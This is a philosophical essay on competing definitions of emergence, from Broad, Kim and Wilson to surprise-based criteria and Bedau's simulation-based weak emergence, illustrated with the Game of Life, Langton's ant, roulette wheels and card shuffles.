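Kim (2009) doubts that Broad's version is coherent. If "deducible" means deducible by people, then emergence depends on how clever people are. If it means deducible by Kim's idealised version of the archangel, who misses no proof, then whatever the archangel cannot deduce does not follow from the premises. But Broad also says that the parts completely determine the property. If the parts and their laws determine it, it does follow, so the property would both follow and not follow from the same facts.

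Chalmers can answer that the parts determine the property only with the help of the extra laws, and that these laws are not among the premises. Kim rejects this as a reading of Broad because he thinks Broad meant that the parts and their own laws determine the property. Kim's reading seems too strict. Broad's explanation of "completely determined" says only that whenever the elements combine in a certain way, the compound has certain properties, and a separate law could guarantee that. Even if Kim is right about Broad, Chalmers's version contains no contradiction.

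### The exclusion argument

Kim's better-known argument grants that strong emergence is coherent and asks what an emergent property could do. Emergentists want emergent properties to have effects, including physical effects. They say that we have cities and spaceships because minds emerged. The exclusion argument, as Kim sets it out in the 2006 paper, shows how hard this is to maintain. Applied to thirst, it runs as follows:

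1. Suppose that thirst causes a wish for water and that both are emergent. Thirst emerges from a brain state P, and the wish emerges from a later brain state P*.
2. P* guarantees the wish, whatever happened beforehand. Thirst can therefore cause the wish only by causing P*. Similarly, people relieve pain by acting on the nervous system, which is why they take ibuprofen.
3. Thirst must therefore have a physical effect, P*. This is downward causation, from the higher level to the lower.
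4. But P guarantees thirst, and thirst guarantees P*. So P guarantees P* and qualifies as its cause.
5. This is not a chain in which P causes thirst and thirst then causes P*, because emergence is not a causal process.
6. Either thirst does no causal work, or P* has two sufficient causes every time, like a window that two stones hit at the same moment.

Kim finds it highly implausible that every such effect has two sufficient causes, and adds that emergent properties were supposed to contribute something new. He concludes that emergentism requires downward causation but cannot accommodate it.

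This doesn't rule out an underivable property that has no effects at all, but few emergentists would be satisfied with one. Samuel Alexander wrote that something without effects "might as well, and undoubtedly would in time be abolished".

Wilson breaks the problem into six premises that cannot all be true together. Each has its opponents:

| Premise | Who denies it |
|---|---|
| Higher-level features depend on physical ones | Substance dualists |
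| Both kinds of feature are real | Eliminativists, who say that the higher-level features don't exist |
| Higher-level features have effects | Epiphenomenalists |
| Higher-level features are distinct from the physical ones they depend on | Reductive physicalists, such as Kim |
| Every physical effect has a purely physical cause | Strong emergentists |
| Apart from cases like the two stones, effects don't have two separate sufficient causes | Weak emergentists, in Wilson's sense |

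Only the last two rows leave higher-level features that are real, dependent, distinct and effective, and Wilson builds an account of emergence on each.

### More powers or fewer

Wilson defines strong and weak emergence by causal powers, meaning what a feature enables a thing to bring about. A feature is strongly emergent if it depends on a physical feature but has at least one power that the physical feature lacks. It is weakly emergent if it depends on a physical feature and its powers are some, but not all, of that feature's powers.

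Suppose a brain state can make someone reach for a glass, make them say they are thirsty, and produce a particular reading on an electrode. Thirst can cause the first two but not the third, because the exact reading depends on details of the brain state that have nothing to do with being thirsty. If a different brain state had made the person thirsty, they would still have reached for the glass. So thirst and the brain state have different sets of powers and cannot be the same thing. Yet the reaching does not have two competing causes, because a single power produces it, and thirst and the brain state share that power.

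This answers Kim without any new physics. Wilson also drops the requirement that emergent properties be underivable, allowing that a weakly emergent feature may follow from the physical facts. (Bedau uses "weak emergence" differently, for what only a simulation can reveal.) Wilson doesn't use underivability to define strong emergence either. Some artificial systems are unpredictable, although nobody thinks they have new fundamental powers.

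Critics such as John Heil and Alyssa Ney object that a shorter list of powers might just be a less detailed description of the brain state. Wilson grants that the definition doesn't rule this out, but puts the burden of proof on the critics, because the sciences appear to deal with real things at many levels. That reply is fair if one already believes in those things, but it gives a skeptic little reason to accept them.

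The account is also very broad. Wilson counts rocks, planets and tables as weakly emergent because physicists can describe their motion without quantum details. Gliders and flocks plausibly qualify for similar reasons. But if every stone is emergent, the definition does little to explain why people call a flock emergent but not a heap of stones.

### The collapse objection

Strong emergence faces another objection, which the philosopher Elanor Taylor named the collapse objection in 2015. Suppose that a brain state gives rise to an emergent feature with a new power, such as the power to move an arm. The brain state is then disposed to produce something that can move an arm. A complete description of the brain state has to mention this disposition, so anyone who reads the description can deduce the supposedly new power.

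The same reasoning applies to Broad's example. A piece of silver on its own is disposed to form a white solid with chlorine. The "most complete knowledge" of silver in isolation includes this disposition, so Broad's last condition can never hold. Hempel and Oppenheim's remark about water thus becomes an argument that nothing is strongly emergent.

Broad could refuse to count knowledge of such dispositions as knowledge of the parts. But he can't exclude all dispositions, because physicists characterise even an electron's charge by how it makes the electron attract and repel other things. He would need a principled reason to include charge but exclude the disposition to form a white solid.

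Wilson offers several ways to draw the line, three of which any strong emergentist could use. The first is to distinguish powers that a thing has directly from powers that it has only through something else. A person who can phone a plumber, for example, has the power to mend a pipe only through the plumber. The second is to distinguish a thin sense of "disposition" from a more substantial one. The third is to say that the power may belong to a new object, such as a person, and not to the arrangement of neurons.

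Wilson's preferred answer ties powers to fundamental interactions. A magnet attracts pins because of electromagnetism, not gravity. Likewise, a brain state might have a certain power only if there is a new, non-physical interaction in addition to the physical ones.

This is the most informative reply because it specifies what the world would have to contain for strong emergence to occur. But it depends on which interactions count as physical. Wilson points out that physicists introduced the weak nuclear interaction after energy seemed to go missing in beta decay, a kind of radioactivity, and treats this as a respectable precedent for forces that appear only in composite things such as nuclei. Physicists then made the weak interaction part of physics. If they did the same with a force that appeared only in large molecules, its effects would follow from physics, and the molecules would no longer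 be strongly emergent. Wilson avoids this result for minds by stipulating that nothing fundamentally mental counts as physical, but that stipulation doesn't cover chemistry.

### What the particles in a brain would have to do

Many physicists have a more direct objection. A brain consists of electrons and nuclei, and known physical laws describe how these particles behave. If a strongly emergent power moved an arm, some particles in the brain would have to behave differently from what those laws predict, so the laws would be false or incomplete inside brains. In *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics* (2021), the physicist Sean Carroll argues that we know these laws well enough to be sceptical of any such change. *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, which Carroll wrote with Achyuth Parola, classifies this sort of emergence as a separate type.

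Chalmers agrees that downward causation would make low-level laws an incomplete guide even to low-level events. He knows of no compelling evidence for downward causation outside consciousness, and he considers quantum measurement the most likely place to find it. On some interpretations of quantum mechanics, a system changes in a special way whenever someone measures it, and what counts as a measurement may depend on high-level properties.

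But Chalmers separates emergent behaviour from emergent qualities. Consciousness could be a new quality that does not affect how any particle moves. The physicists' objection would then not apply, but pain would also play no part in making people say they are in pain.

Wilson replies that the known laws need not be false. Newton's law F = ma relates a body's acceleration to the total force on it but doesn't specify which forces exist, so it would remain true if another force existed. The same goes for Schrödinger's equation. The list of known forces would be incomplete, but physicists have added to that list before. They could look for a new interaction as they investigated beta decay, by checking whether energy appears to go missing.

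This makes strong emergence an empirical hypothesis, which is better than merely claiming that nobody will ever find a deduction. The evidence for it so far is thin. Wilson sees little support for strong emergence in complex systems without minds, and bases the case for it on free will. Butterfield recalls a similar hypothesis that failed. In the 1970s the physicist Anthony Leggett suspected that superfluid helium, a liquid that flows without friction, would require new forces, but ordinary quantum mechanics turned out to explain it.

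### Emergence that someone can derive

Butterfield avoids these difficulties by dropping the requirement that emergent properties be underivable. He defines emergence as behaviour that is novel and robust relative to a comparison class, which is often the system's parts. Behaviour is novel if it has features that are absent from the comparison class or cannot be defined in its terms, and robust if it stays the same under various assumptions about that class. He defines reduction as deducing one theory from another with the help of suitable definitions.

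In *Less is Different*, Butterfield (2011) argues that letting a quantity in a theory grow without limit can make it possible to deduce something novel, even though a valid deduction adds no content to its premises. One of his examples is a roulette wheel that the mathematician Henri Poincaré analysed. The wheel has N equal arcs, alternately red and black. Nobody knows exactly how the croupier's habits and the wheel's defects affect where it stops, so an unknown probability density describes the stopping point. Poincaré showed that as N grows, the probability of red approaches ½ for any density whose slope stays within some fixed limit, because the arcs become so narrow that a red arc and the black one beside it have almost the same chance.

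For example, suppose positions on the wheel run from 0 to 1 and the density is 2x, which strongly favours the high numbers. The probability of stopping between two positions is then the difference between their squares. If the wheel has two arcs and red comes first, red covers 0 to ½ and has a probability of only ¼. With four arcs, red covers 0 to ¼ and ½ to ¾, and its probability is 1/16 + (9/16 − 4/16) = 3/8. With N arcs, its probability is ½ − 1/(2N), which is 0.49 for about 50 arcs, roughly the number casinos use.

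In the limit, the equal odds of red and black are robust, because they don't depend on how the wheel is biased. They can also be deduced. Butterfield admits that equal odds are hardly surprising in themselves, but he finds it surprising that they follow from an arbitrary density.

But for any fixed number of arcs, a density with steep enough peaks over the red arcs makes red almost certain. So a theory that covers only finite numbers of arcs doesn't imply equal odds. As with statistical mechanics, whether the behaviour can be derived depends on the starting theory.

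No real wheel has infinitely many arcs. Butterfield therefore adds that a weaker form of the behaviour, in this case approximately equal odds, already occurs with finitely many arcs, and that only this weaker form is physically real. He says the same about changes of state such as the one in a cooling magnet, which are perfectly sharp only in an infinite system. This is a sensible answer to the physicists who hold that emergence requires infinitely many particles.

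Butterfield also claims that emergence is logically independent of both reduction and supervenience. Whether behaviour is emergent does not determine whether it is reducible or whether it supervenes, and vice versa. For example, the roulette wheel's behaviour is both emergent and reducible, while the weight of a heap is reducible but not emergent. Reduction does imply supervenience, because he treats supervenience as a looser form of reduction that allows infinitely long definitions.

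Butterfield uses entangled quantum particles as an example of emergence without supervenience. Their joint state does not follow from the separate state of each particle, and experiments on them reveal correlations that the separate states do not determine.

Arithmetic is a case of supervenience without reduction or emergence. The notions of number, addition and multiplication determine which sentences of arithmetic are true. But the logician Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true ones. Arithmetical truth is therefore determined by these basic notions but not definable in terms of them. Butterfield sees nothing novel in arithmetical truth. If he is right, determination without derivability, which Broad relied on, isn't enough for emergence.

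The combination is also rarer than it looks. A theorem that Evert Beth proved in 1953 implies that in a large class of formal theories, whenever some terms fix the meaning of another, that term can be explicitly defined using them, although the definition might be extremely long. The theorem doesn't apply to the arithmetic example because that example considers only the standard numbers and ignores other structures that satisfy the same axioms.

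This claim of independence is modest. *Appearing Out of Nowhere* (2014), a study of how spacetime might emerge in quantum gravity, draws the lesson that emergence and reduction have no necessary connection. Butterfield notes that some law of nature might still link them.

His definition handles the test cases better than Broad's. It excludes the weight of the heap, which is not novel, and the order of a sorted deck, which shuffling destroys. It can include the magnet and the flock. But it also seems to include noise, since the equal odds of red and black are a statistical regularity in a series of random spins. Butterfield would probably not mind, because he doubts that "emergence" has a single best meaning. He also concedes that the choice of comparison class can be vague, and that people may differ over what is striking enough to call novel.

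## Is emergence only what surprises an observer?

Butterfield concedes that people may find different things striking, but other writers make the observer's reaction part of the definition. They call a property emergent if people who know how a system works still don't expect the system to have it.

Chalmers worked towards this view in *Thoughts on emergence*, which he posted to an online discussion group in October 1990. He starts from four examples that people readily call emergent: patterns in the Game of Life, the operating system that overloads at around 35 users, the intelligence that evolution produces, and connectionist networks, now usually called neural networks, whose very simple units produce behaviour that looks intelligent. He then tries six definitions and finds a case that causes trouble for each of the first five:

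1. Emergent properties cannot be deduced from the parts at all. None of the four examples would qualify, because each can be deduced from low-level facts, perhaps with great difficulty.
2. Emergent properties are those that the parts lack. This is the novelty criterion, which lets in filing cabinets and decks of cards.
3. Emergent properties are deducible but not reducible. Learning, for example, could exist in a universe without protons, so its laws may not reduce to those of physics. But Chalmers finds "reduction" almost as murky as "emergence", and he can't see how the Game of Life or the operating system would fit.
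4. Emergent properties are interesting, non-obvious consequences of low-level properties. This excludes the XOR gate, which is obvious, but not the COBOL program. What the program computes is a far from obvious consequence of what the circuits do.
5. Emergence occurs when simple mechanisms, combined in simple ways, produce complex and interesting behaviour. The COBOL program no longer qualifies, because a programmer combined the mechanisms in a complicated way. Connectionist networks, the Game of Life and evolution do. The operating system is the problem this time, since its design is complicated too.
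6. Emergence occurs when a designed system has interesting properties that were not among the designer's goals. This covers the operating system, because nobody was aiming for the number 35.

Chalmers is happiest with a combination of the last two, though he doubts that any single definition will do.

### Something for nothing

Two intuitions remain after this process. One is that emergence gives us "something for nothing", because simple rules produce far more than anyone seems to have put in. The other is that an emergent property was not among the designer's goals.

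The first intuition sorts many of the ten test cases well. It includes the glider and the flock, and excludes the weight of a heap and random noise because they are not interesting. But as he points out, it also excludes many biological systems, presumably the brain among them, because their parts are not combined in simple ways. Neural networks are a less clear case than he suggests. The rule for training one may be simple, but the trained network's connection strengths are as intricate as any COBOL program. Whether the network qualifies depends on whether "combining" refers to the training or to the trained network.

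The second intuition seems to require a designer, which evolution doesn't have. Chalmers replies that the appearance of design is enough, because he regards emergence as psychological. In a follow-up, he describes three ways to think of evolution as having a goal. Intelligence is emergent if the goal is to copy genes or to produce organisms that survive and reproduce, but not if the goal is to make organisms strong, fast and intelligent. Chalmers considers all three ways valid, so one person who knows all the facts can conclude either that intelligence is emergent or that it isn't.

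Chalmers also treats "something for nothing" as a special case of "not among the designer's goals", but a designer can get something for nothing that was also a goal. As he says himself, people who build neural networks hope for intelligent behaviour. The Game of Life may be similar. Cooper (2011), in *Definability in the Real Universe*, quotes the musician Brian Eno as saying that Conway apparently spent about a year refining the rules. If Conway was trying to get lifelike patterns, they were a goal too. It would be better to say that the designer did not specify the property, whether or not anyone wanted it.

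### Unexpected given the rules

In 2002 Chalmers defined a high-level phenomenon as "weakly emergent" with respect to a low-level domain if truths about the phenomenon are unexpected given the principles that govern the domain. Someone who knew only the rules of the Game of Life might well not expect gliders, so gliders are weakly emergent even though they can be derived from those rules. Weak emergence requires no new laws of nature. Chalmers thinks it even supports physicalism, because it shows how things that seem irreducible can follow from simple laws.

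A later version of the definition, which the website Closer To Truth quotes, adds that the phenomenon must arise from the low-level domain. Without this clause, next week's lottery numbers would be weakly emergent with respect to the rules of the Game of Life, since nobody could expect them on the basis of those rules.

Something can be "unexpected given the principles" without being surprising. People who have watched gliders for years expect them because of what they have seen, not because of the rules alone. This makes Chalmers's definition more stable than one that depends on how people feel, but it still needs a standard for how much someone may reason from the rules. Ten seconds of thought would not reveal a glider, an afternoon with squared paper might, and a being that could calculate without limit would expect everything that follows from the rules. Chalmers calls the definition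 a first approximation and grants that it depends partly on how we understand "unexpected".

### Design, observation and surprise

In *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère (1999) turned surprise into an explicit test. Researchers in artificial life build systems, often simulations, that behave like living things. Ronald and colleagues object to a double standard in how unexpected behaviour is treated. If a bank's accounting program behaves unexpectedly, the programmer starts debugging, but if a group of simulated creatures does, researchers may report "emergent behaviour" without looking for the cause.

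The test has three conditions:

- Design: a designer builds the system by describing local interactions between its components in a language L1.
- Observation: an observer who fully knows the design describes the behaviour of the whole system over time in a language L2.
- Surprise: L1 and L2 are distinct, and the causal link between the interactions and the behaviour is not obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised.

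The designer and the observer can be the same person. The test is modeled on Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence, which also relies on a human judge instead of a definition.

One of the paper's examples is Langton's ant, a simulated ant on a grid of black and white cells. On each move, the ant goes forward one cell. If the new cell is white, the ant paints it black and turns right. If it is black, the ant paints it white and turns left. On an all-white grid, the first four moves take the ant around a square of four cells, painting them all black. On its fifth move it lands on a black cell, paints it white and turns left, out of the square. Its path then looks irregular for about 10,000 moves, after which it settles into a repeating cycle of 104 moves that carries it away along a diagonal, leaving a trail called a highway.

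L1 has words only for single moves, colours and turns, while L2 has words for patterns spanning thousands of cells, such as "highway". An observer can know all the rules and still not see why they produce a highway. Ronald and colleagues therefore count the highway as emergent.

Ronald and colleagues reject Luc Steels's example of a robot that follows walls. The robot is programmed only to seek walls and avoid obstacles. Steels called the wall-following emergent because the robot neither senses nor uses the idea of keeping an equal distance from the wall. Ronald and colleagues reply that anyone who knows the two instructions can easily work out what the robot will do. The XOR gate fails their test for the same reason.

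*Surprise versus unsurprise* (Ronald and Sipper, 2001) explicitly restricts the test to systems that people engineer, so it doesn't apply to the heap of stones, the magnet, real flocks or consciousness. Oddly, a simulated flock can pass the test, but the test can't be applied to the real flock it imitates.

*The Machine as Data* (2015) objects that the test falls back on surprise without really answering what emergence is. *On Complexity and Emergence* is more forgiving, since Ronald and colleagues claimed to offer only a test, not a definition. That defence is fair, but even a test has to classify cases correctly.

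### A card trick and an explained magnet

The obvious objection to using surprise as a criterion is that anything can surprise someone who knows little enough about it. A person who had never weighed anything might be surprised that weights add up. Ronald and colleagues address this objection by requiring the observer to know the design. But people can fail to foresee the consequences of rules they know perfectly well.

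The test's three conditions look too broad when applied to a deck of cards. In a perfect shuffle, the dealer cuts a 52-card deck exactly in half and interleaves the halves one card at a time, leaving the top card on top. Eight perfect shuffles return the deck to its original order. The rule specifies only where each card goes, while the result concerns the order of the whole deck, and most people who know the rule would not expect the result. The restored order therefore counts as emergent under the three conditions.

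If the positions in the deck are numbered from 0 at the top to 51 at the bottom, a perfect shuffle doubles each card's position number and subtracts 51 if the result is more than 51. For example, the card in position 10 moves to 20, and the card in position 30 moves to 60 − 51 = 9. Apart from the subtractions, eight shuffles multiply the position number by 256. Since 256 = 5 × 51 + 1, subtracting the multiples of 51 returns each card to where it started.

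Ronald and colleagues anticipate cases like this. They write that people are easily surprised, so what matters is how long the surprise lasts and how hard it is to connect the rules with the behaviour. By this standard, the deck stops being emergent as soon as the observer has followed the arithmetic.

If emergence required surprise, a magnet would stop being emergent once physicists came to expect its behaviour. McKenzie recounts that scientists debated for decades whether interactions between near neighbours could produce order across a whole system. The Ising model showed that they could. In this simplified model of a magnet, each atom points up or down and tends to match its neighbours. Physicists who learned the model as students are no longer surprised that a cooling magnet becomes ordered, but the atoms in a bar of iron line up as they did before. People still call magnets emergent,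 so a criterion that requires surprise is too narrow.

Ronald and colleagues accept a similar result for simulated flocks. In 1987 Craig Reynolds gave simulated birds three rules: avoid crowding their neighbours, match their heading and stay close to them. The flock parted smoothly around obstacles and came together again. Ronald and colleagues say this was clearly emergence at the time, but that it may no longer pass the test because animators now use the technique so widely.

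In *Engineering Emergence*, Stepney, Polack and Turner reject the surprise criterion. They write that it would make gliders emergent only the first time we see them, and not even then if someone had warned us. They argue that a scientific property cannot depend on an observer's ignorance. They keep the requirement of two distinct languages but replace surprise with novelty. Yet their examples of emergence then include the memory of a computer chip and the execution of any computer program. Without the surprise criterion to exclude such cases, the COBOL program qualifies again.

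### Surprise that lasts

Someone who defines emergence by surprise could say that only persistent surprise counts. In *Engineering, Emergent Engineering, and Artificial Life*, Ronald and Sipper imagine an engineer who trains a neural network to recognise troublemakers at the entrance to a city hall. It recognises 98.5% of faces in the laboratory, but only 2.3% on its first day in use. The engineer finds that the lighting is different. That explains the failure in L2, the language of faces and recognition rates, but the engineer cannot explain it in L1, the language of neurons and connection strengths, and can only retrain the network on site.

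Ronald and Sipper say that even when such a network works, its designers are surprised whenever they think hard about it. They call this "unsurprising surprise", compare it to planning your own surprise party, and expect it to fade over the years as engineers come to understand their methods. Lewes said much the same about water. The position is consistent, but an engineer who uses a network every day may not feel surprised at all. The engineer still lacks an explanation, and "surprise" seems the wrong name for that.

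Reports of surprise can also be unreliable. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes about simulated evolution, defines surprise as seeing an outcome that differs significantly from what one expected, and warns that hindsight bias makes it hard to appreciate another person's surprise. Once we know that the ant builds a highway, it is easy to think we would have guessed it. Ronald and colleagues suggest that experimenters record their expectations before they run the system. This would make the reports more reliable, but it wouldn't make people with different expectations agree.

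### One circle, several verdicts

If emergence depends on what an observer expects, two observers can reach different verdicts on the same system. Vega and Nowzari (2025) accept this in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* and give an example. Six agents are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. They move at speed 1, so each lap takes 2π (about 6.3) seconds.

Observers who can measure the agents' positions will agree on what the agents are doing. Vega and Nowzari call the behaviour "milling" if the average speed is above zero and the "circliness" is exactly zero. Circliness is the difference between the agents' largest and smallest distances from the centre, divided by the smallest. Here every distance is 1, so the circliness is (1 − 1)/1 = 0, and the agents are milling.

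But the positions don't reveal how the agents produce the circle, and Vega and Nowzari's verdict on emergence depends on what the observer believes about that:

| What the observer believes | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The six agents are parts of one rotating object, like ducks on a merry-go-round | No emergence |
| They are separate but don't interact, and outside forces or preset paths carry them round | Nominal emergence |
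| Each turns one way if it sees another agent ahead and the other way if it doesn't | Weak emergence |
| Each follows a controller that someone designed to keep the group circling a target | Weak emergence |

Vega and Nowzari use their own definitions, calling emergence nominal if the agents' movements don't depend on one another and weak if they do. They add the observer's knowledge of how the system works to Ryan's scope and resolution, and conclude that emergence is ultimately subjective.

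The example doesn't support such a strong conclusion. The observers disagree because they have different beliefs about how the agents work internally, and at most one set of beliefs is correct. If someone took the agents apart and showed everyone how they work, the observers would have no reason to disagree. Doctors can reach different diagnoses from the same symptoms without the disease being subjective. By Vega and Nowzari's own definitions, whether the agents respond to one another is a fact about the agents.

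Their other example is better evidence of a disagreement that knowledge won't settle. They report that engineers tend to call a drone light show a swarm because the drones successfully form a picture, such as a bird. Biologists and psychologists say it isn't a swarm because they care about how the pattern forms. Both groups could know exactly how the show works and still disagree. But they disagree about which criterion to use, not about what surprises them.

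### Can a relative property be a real one?

Chalmers makes a better case that emergence is relative to observers. He calls it a psychological property, not a "metaphysical absolute", because it depends partly on what an observer finds interesting and how hard they find the deduction. Bonabeau and Dessalles also give the observer an explicit role in *Detection and emergence* (1997), where they treat emergence as a kind of detection.

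A property can legitimately depend on the observer. A crossword can be hard for one person and easy for another, and neither is mistaken. In the same way, Langton's highway could be emergent for a newcomer and not for someone who understood it completely. The two verdicts don't conflict as long as we say whose point of view we mean.

Defining emergence as what surprises an observer doesn't fit the way people argue about it. Writers disagree about whether temperature is emergent, even though they all know what it measures and none of them is surprised by it. If "emergent" meant only "unexpected to me", they would have nothing to disagree about.

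### Theories instead of people

A week after Chalmers's post, Schraudolph (1990) replied in the same discussion group. Schraudolph liked the attempt but objected to putting words such as "interesting" and "unanticipated" into a definition. The first makes emergence subjective, and the second brings in a designer's purposes. Schraudolph preferred a definition by the philosopher Paul Churchland, which compares two theories. A property that belongs to one theory is emergent with respect to another if it meets three conditions:

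- It has real instances.
- It occurs together with some property or complex feature that the other theory recognises.
- It cannot be reduced to any property that the other theory contains or can define.

Schraudolph grants that this makes almost every interesting property of a composite system emergent. To remove the trivial cases, he adds that the property must not be deducible from the feature it occurs with.

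Schraudolph's example is thrashing. A computer thrashes when its programs need more memory than it has, so it spends most of its time moving data to and from the disk. The theory of computers that don't move data this way has no concept of thrashing. Average users can't work out why their machine has slowed to a crawl, so thrashing may be non-trivially emergent for them, but it is trivial for a specialist with a well-developed theory of memory management. Schraudolph suggests that people talk about emergence most in fields where such theories are still underdeveloped.

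Schraudolph's definition is more precise than asking who is surprised, and it explains why experts and beginners disagree about what is emergent. But it replaces what an observer expects with what the observer's theory implies, and these can differ. The rules of the Game of Life, together with a starting position, imply every glider that will appear. By Schraudolph's standard, gliders are therefore only trivially emergent for anyone who knows the rules and starting position, even someone who would never have thought of a glider. His definition thus excludes the Game of Life, the first of Chalmers's core examples of emergence.

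Schraudolph also thought that he had formalised Chalmers's definition in terms of the designer's goals, and asked whether he had missed a nuance. He had missed the difference between foreseeing something and aiming at it. Any engineer expects an operating system to overload at some point, but nobody builds one to overload. An engineer with a good enough theory might predict the figure of 35. The overload would then be trivial for Schraudolph, but it would still not be one of the designer's goals.

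Neither approach captures the fact that some consequences take a great deal of work to derive, no matter who derives them. Bedau defines emergence by that work rather than by anyone's reaction to the result.

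## Is it emergent when only simulation reveals it?

*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) calls a state of a whole system weakly emergent if it can be derived from the system's micro rules and the conditions acting on it, but only by simulation. The later *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* adds that the property must be nominally emergent, that is, a kind of property the parts cannot have.

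The derivation may use all the micro facts, including the rules, the state and position of every part, whatever enters or leaves the system, and the outcome of any chance events. Every property of the whole follows from these facts, so Bedau drops Broad's requirement that emergent properties be underivable and asks instead how they must be derived.

Simulating a system here means applying the micro rules to all its parts, one moment after another, until the moment in question. A person can simulate the Game of Life on squared paper, without a computer, and Bedau remarks that natural systems simulate themselves in a trivial sense. The alternative is a short-cut derivation, which skips the intermediate steps. For example, the formula ½gt² gives the distance a stone dropped from a cliff falls in three seconds, about 44 metres, without calculating its position at each earlier moment.

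Bedau imagines a supercalculator that never makes a mistake and works many orders of magnitude faster than any person. Its answers might seem instantaneous to us, but it would still have to go through every step, so the need to simulate doesn't come from human slowness. Whether a property is weakly emergent therefore doesn't depend on the observer, whereas it did when emergence meant surprise. Unlike Lewes's label, it also doesn't change over time, because finding a shortcut would show that the property was never weakly emergent. In a later paper, *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?*, Bedau describes the idea as "explanatory incompressibility".

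The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible if no computation can predict its behaviour with much less work than the system itself does. Bedau equates this with weak emergence, but the two differ because irreducibility usually describes a whole system and weak emergence describes one property of it. A single system can have some properties that take a simulation to derive and others that don't.

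### Five rules for one grid

Bedau illustrates the definition with the Game of Life and four other rules for the same grid:

| Rule | A dead cell comes alive if | A live cell stays alive if |
|---|---|---|
| All Life | always | always |
| Spreading Life | at least one neighbour is alive | always |
| Game of Life | exactly three neighbours are alive | two or three neighbours are alive |
| 3-3 Life | exactly three neighbours are alive | exactly three neighbours are alive |
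| 2-2 Life | exactly two neighbours are alive | exactly two neighbours are alive |

Under All Life, every cell is alive after one step. Under Spreading Life, a single live cell grows into a square with sides 2t + 1 cells long after t steps, so after 1,000 steps there are 2,001² = 4,004,001 live cells. Nobody has to run either rule to know what it will do, so nothing in them is weakly emergent. Cells in Spreading Life respond to their neighbours, so weak emergence requires more than interaction between the parts.

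Some patterns in the Game of Life are almost as easy. A blinker starts as three live cells in a vertical line. The top and bottom cells have only one live neighbour each, so they die. The middle cell has two and survives. The dead cells to its left and right each touch all three live cells, so they come alive, and no other dead cell touches exactly three. The line is now horizontal. By the same reasoning, the next step makes it vertical again, so it is vertical after every even number of steps.

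The glider takes more work. At the start, one cell is alive in row 1, one in row 2 and three in row 3, in the columns shown in the table below. At the first step, the cell in row 1 and the leftmost cell in row 3 die, because each has only one live neighbour. The other three have two or three live neighbours and survive. Two dead cells have exactly three live neighbours and come alive, one in column 1 of row 2 and the other in column 2 of row 4. Applying the rule three more times gives the rest of the table:

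| Step | Live columns in row 1 | In row 2 | In row 3 | In row 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2, 3 | none |
| 1 | none | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 2 |
| 2 | none | 3 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 |
| 3 | none | 2 | 3, 4 | 2, 3 |
| 4 | none | 3 | 4 | 2, 3, 4 |

At step 4 the glider has its original shape again, one row down and one column to the right.

The R pentomino also has five live cells. Three form a vertical line, one sits to the left of the middle cell, and one sits to the right of the top cell. It looks no more complicated than a glider, but it grows irregularly and throws off debris, including gliders. As far as Bedau knows, the only way to find out whether the number of live cells will keep growing forever is to run the game. The growth stops after 1,103 steps, leaving a region of 51 by 109 cells that contains only blinkers and patterns that never change, while the gliders that escaped keep moving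 away. Bedau uses this halt in growth as his main example of weak emergence.

### An emergent mess

Bedau started 3-3 Life and 2-2 Life from the same random pattern. By step 14, 3-3 Life had collapsed into six blinkers and one unchanging pattern. But 2-2 Life produced what Bedau calls slime, a constantly changing mess of live and dead cells, which had grown more than fourfold by step 100. Nearly every starting pattern in 2-2 Life leads to slime. Bedau tried two starting patterns that differed only in the position of one live cell, and after 50 steps both had become the same general kind of slime.

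We can easily predict that the slime will spread, but the only way to find its exact arrangement at step 100 is to go through all 100 steps. The exact arrangement is therefore weakly emergent. Presumably, so is whether the number of live cells at that step is odd or even. But few people would call either of these emergent, and such an arrangement is hard to tell from random noise, so the definition looks too broad here.

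The definition of weak emergence may also include the COBOL program that bothered Chalmers, if there is no easier way to find out what the program will print than to run it. The definition does better with the deck of cards. The order restored by eight perfect shuffles isn't weakly emergent, because a line of arithmetic predicts it. The definition also excludes the XOR gate and the weight of a heap.

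Bedau considers an objection based on a remark by the philosopher Timothy O'Connor. A knife's ability to slice bread is not what emergentists usually have in mind, yet it may well be weakly emergent relative to the knife's molecules. Bedau accepts this, saying that weak emergence is "the rule rather than the exception" and that scientists have to find the interesting cases among many dull ones. Wimsatt made much the same concession about properties that depend on organisation. The concession is reasonable for a technical term, but it means that calling something weakly emergent does little to explain why it deserves attention.

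In *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, Berenstain proposes tightening the definition by also requiring the states of the whole to be algorithmically compressible, meaning that a program shorter than a full list of their details can produce them. The standard measure of compressibility doesn't include how long the program takes to run. By that measure the slime is highly compressible, because a short program can produce it from the rule of 2-2 Life, the starting pattern and the number of steps. The extra condition excludes a mess like the slime only if programs that simply rerun the micro rules don't count.

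### Regularities with a formula

The definition also seems too narrow, because many of the regularities that people call emergent have shortcuts. For example, a glider on an otherwise empty grid must keep repeating its first four steps, moving one square down and one square to the right each time. Simulating those four steps is enough to work out that after four million steps it will be a million squares further down and a million further to the right.

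Bedau agrees that predicting the flight of a lone glider requires no simulation. But predicting whether a random starting pattern will produce a glider usually does. Bedau ran two random patterns. One had produced no glider by step 115, while in the other a glider was emerging by step 26. So a glider's arrival can be weakly emergent even though its flight, which is what impresses people, is not.

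*What Emergence Can Possibly Mean* offers another way to count the glider itself as emergent, based on the map from micro states to macro states instead of on how the system develops. Emergence is "direct" if the map has a compact description, as an average does, and "incompressible" if it doesn't. The glider's emergence is incompressible, since a definition of a glider can hardly be shorter than a list of its cells. But that list is short, with five cells for each of four shapes, so incompressibility is an odd reason to consider a glider special.

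*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) instead defines emergence for observers with limited computing power. An observer who can run the Game of Life for as long as necessary doesn't need the concept of a glider, but one who can't must learn about gliders and their collisions as an approximate substitute for running it. In an experiment with simpler automata, a model that could not run the rule step by step had to recognise more kinds of moving pattern as its computing power grew, up to a point. This definition explains well why the concept of a glider is useful, but it makes emergence depend on the observer's computing power, which Bedau introduced his supercalculator to rule out.

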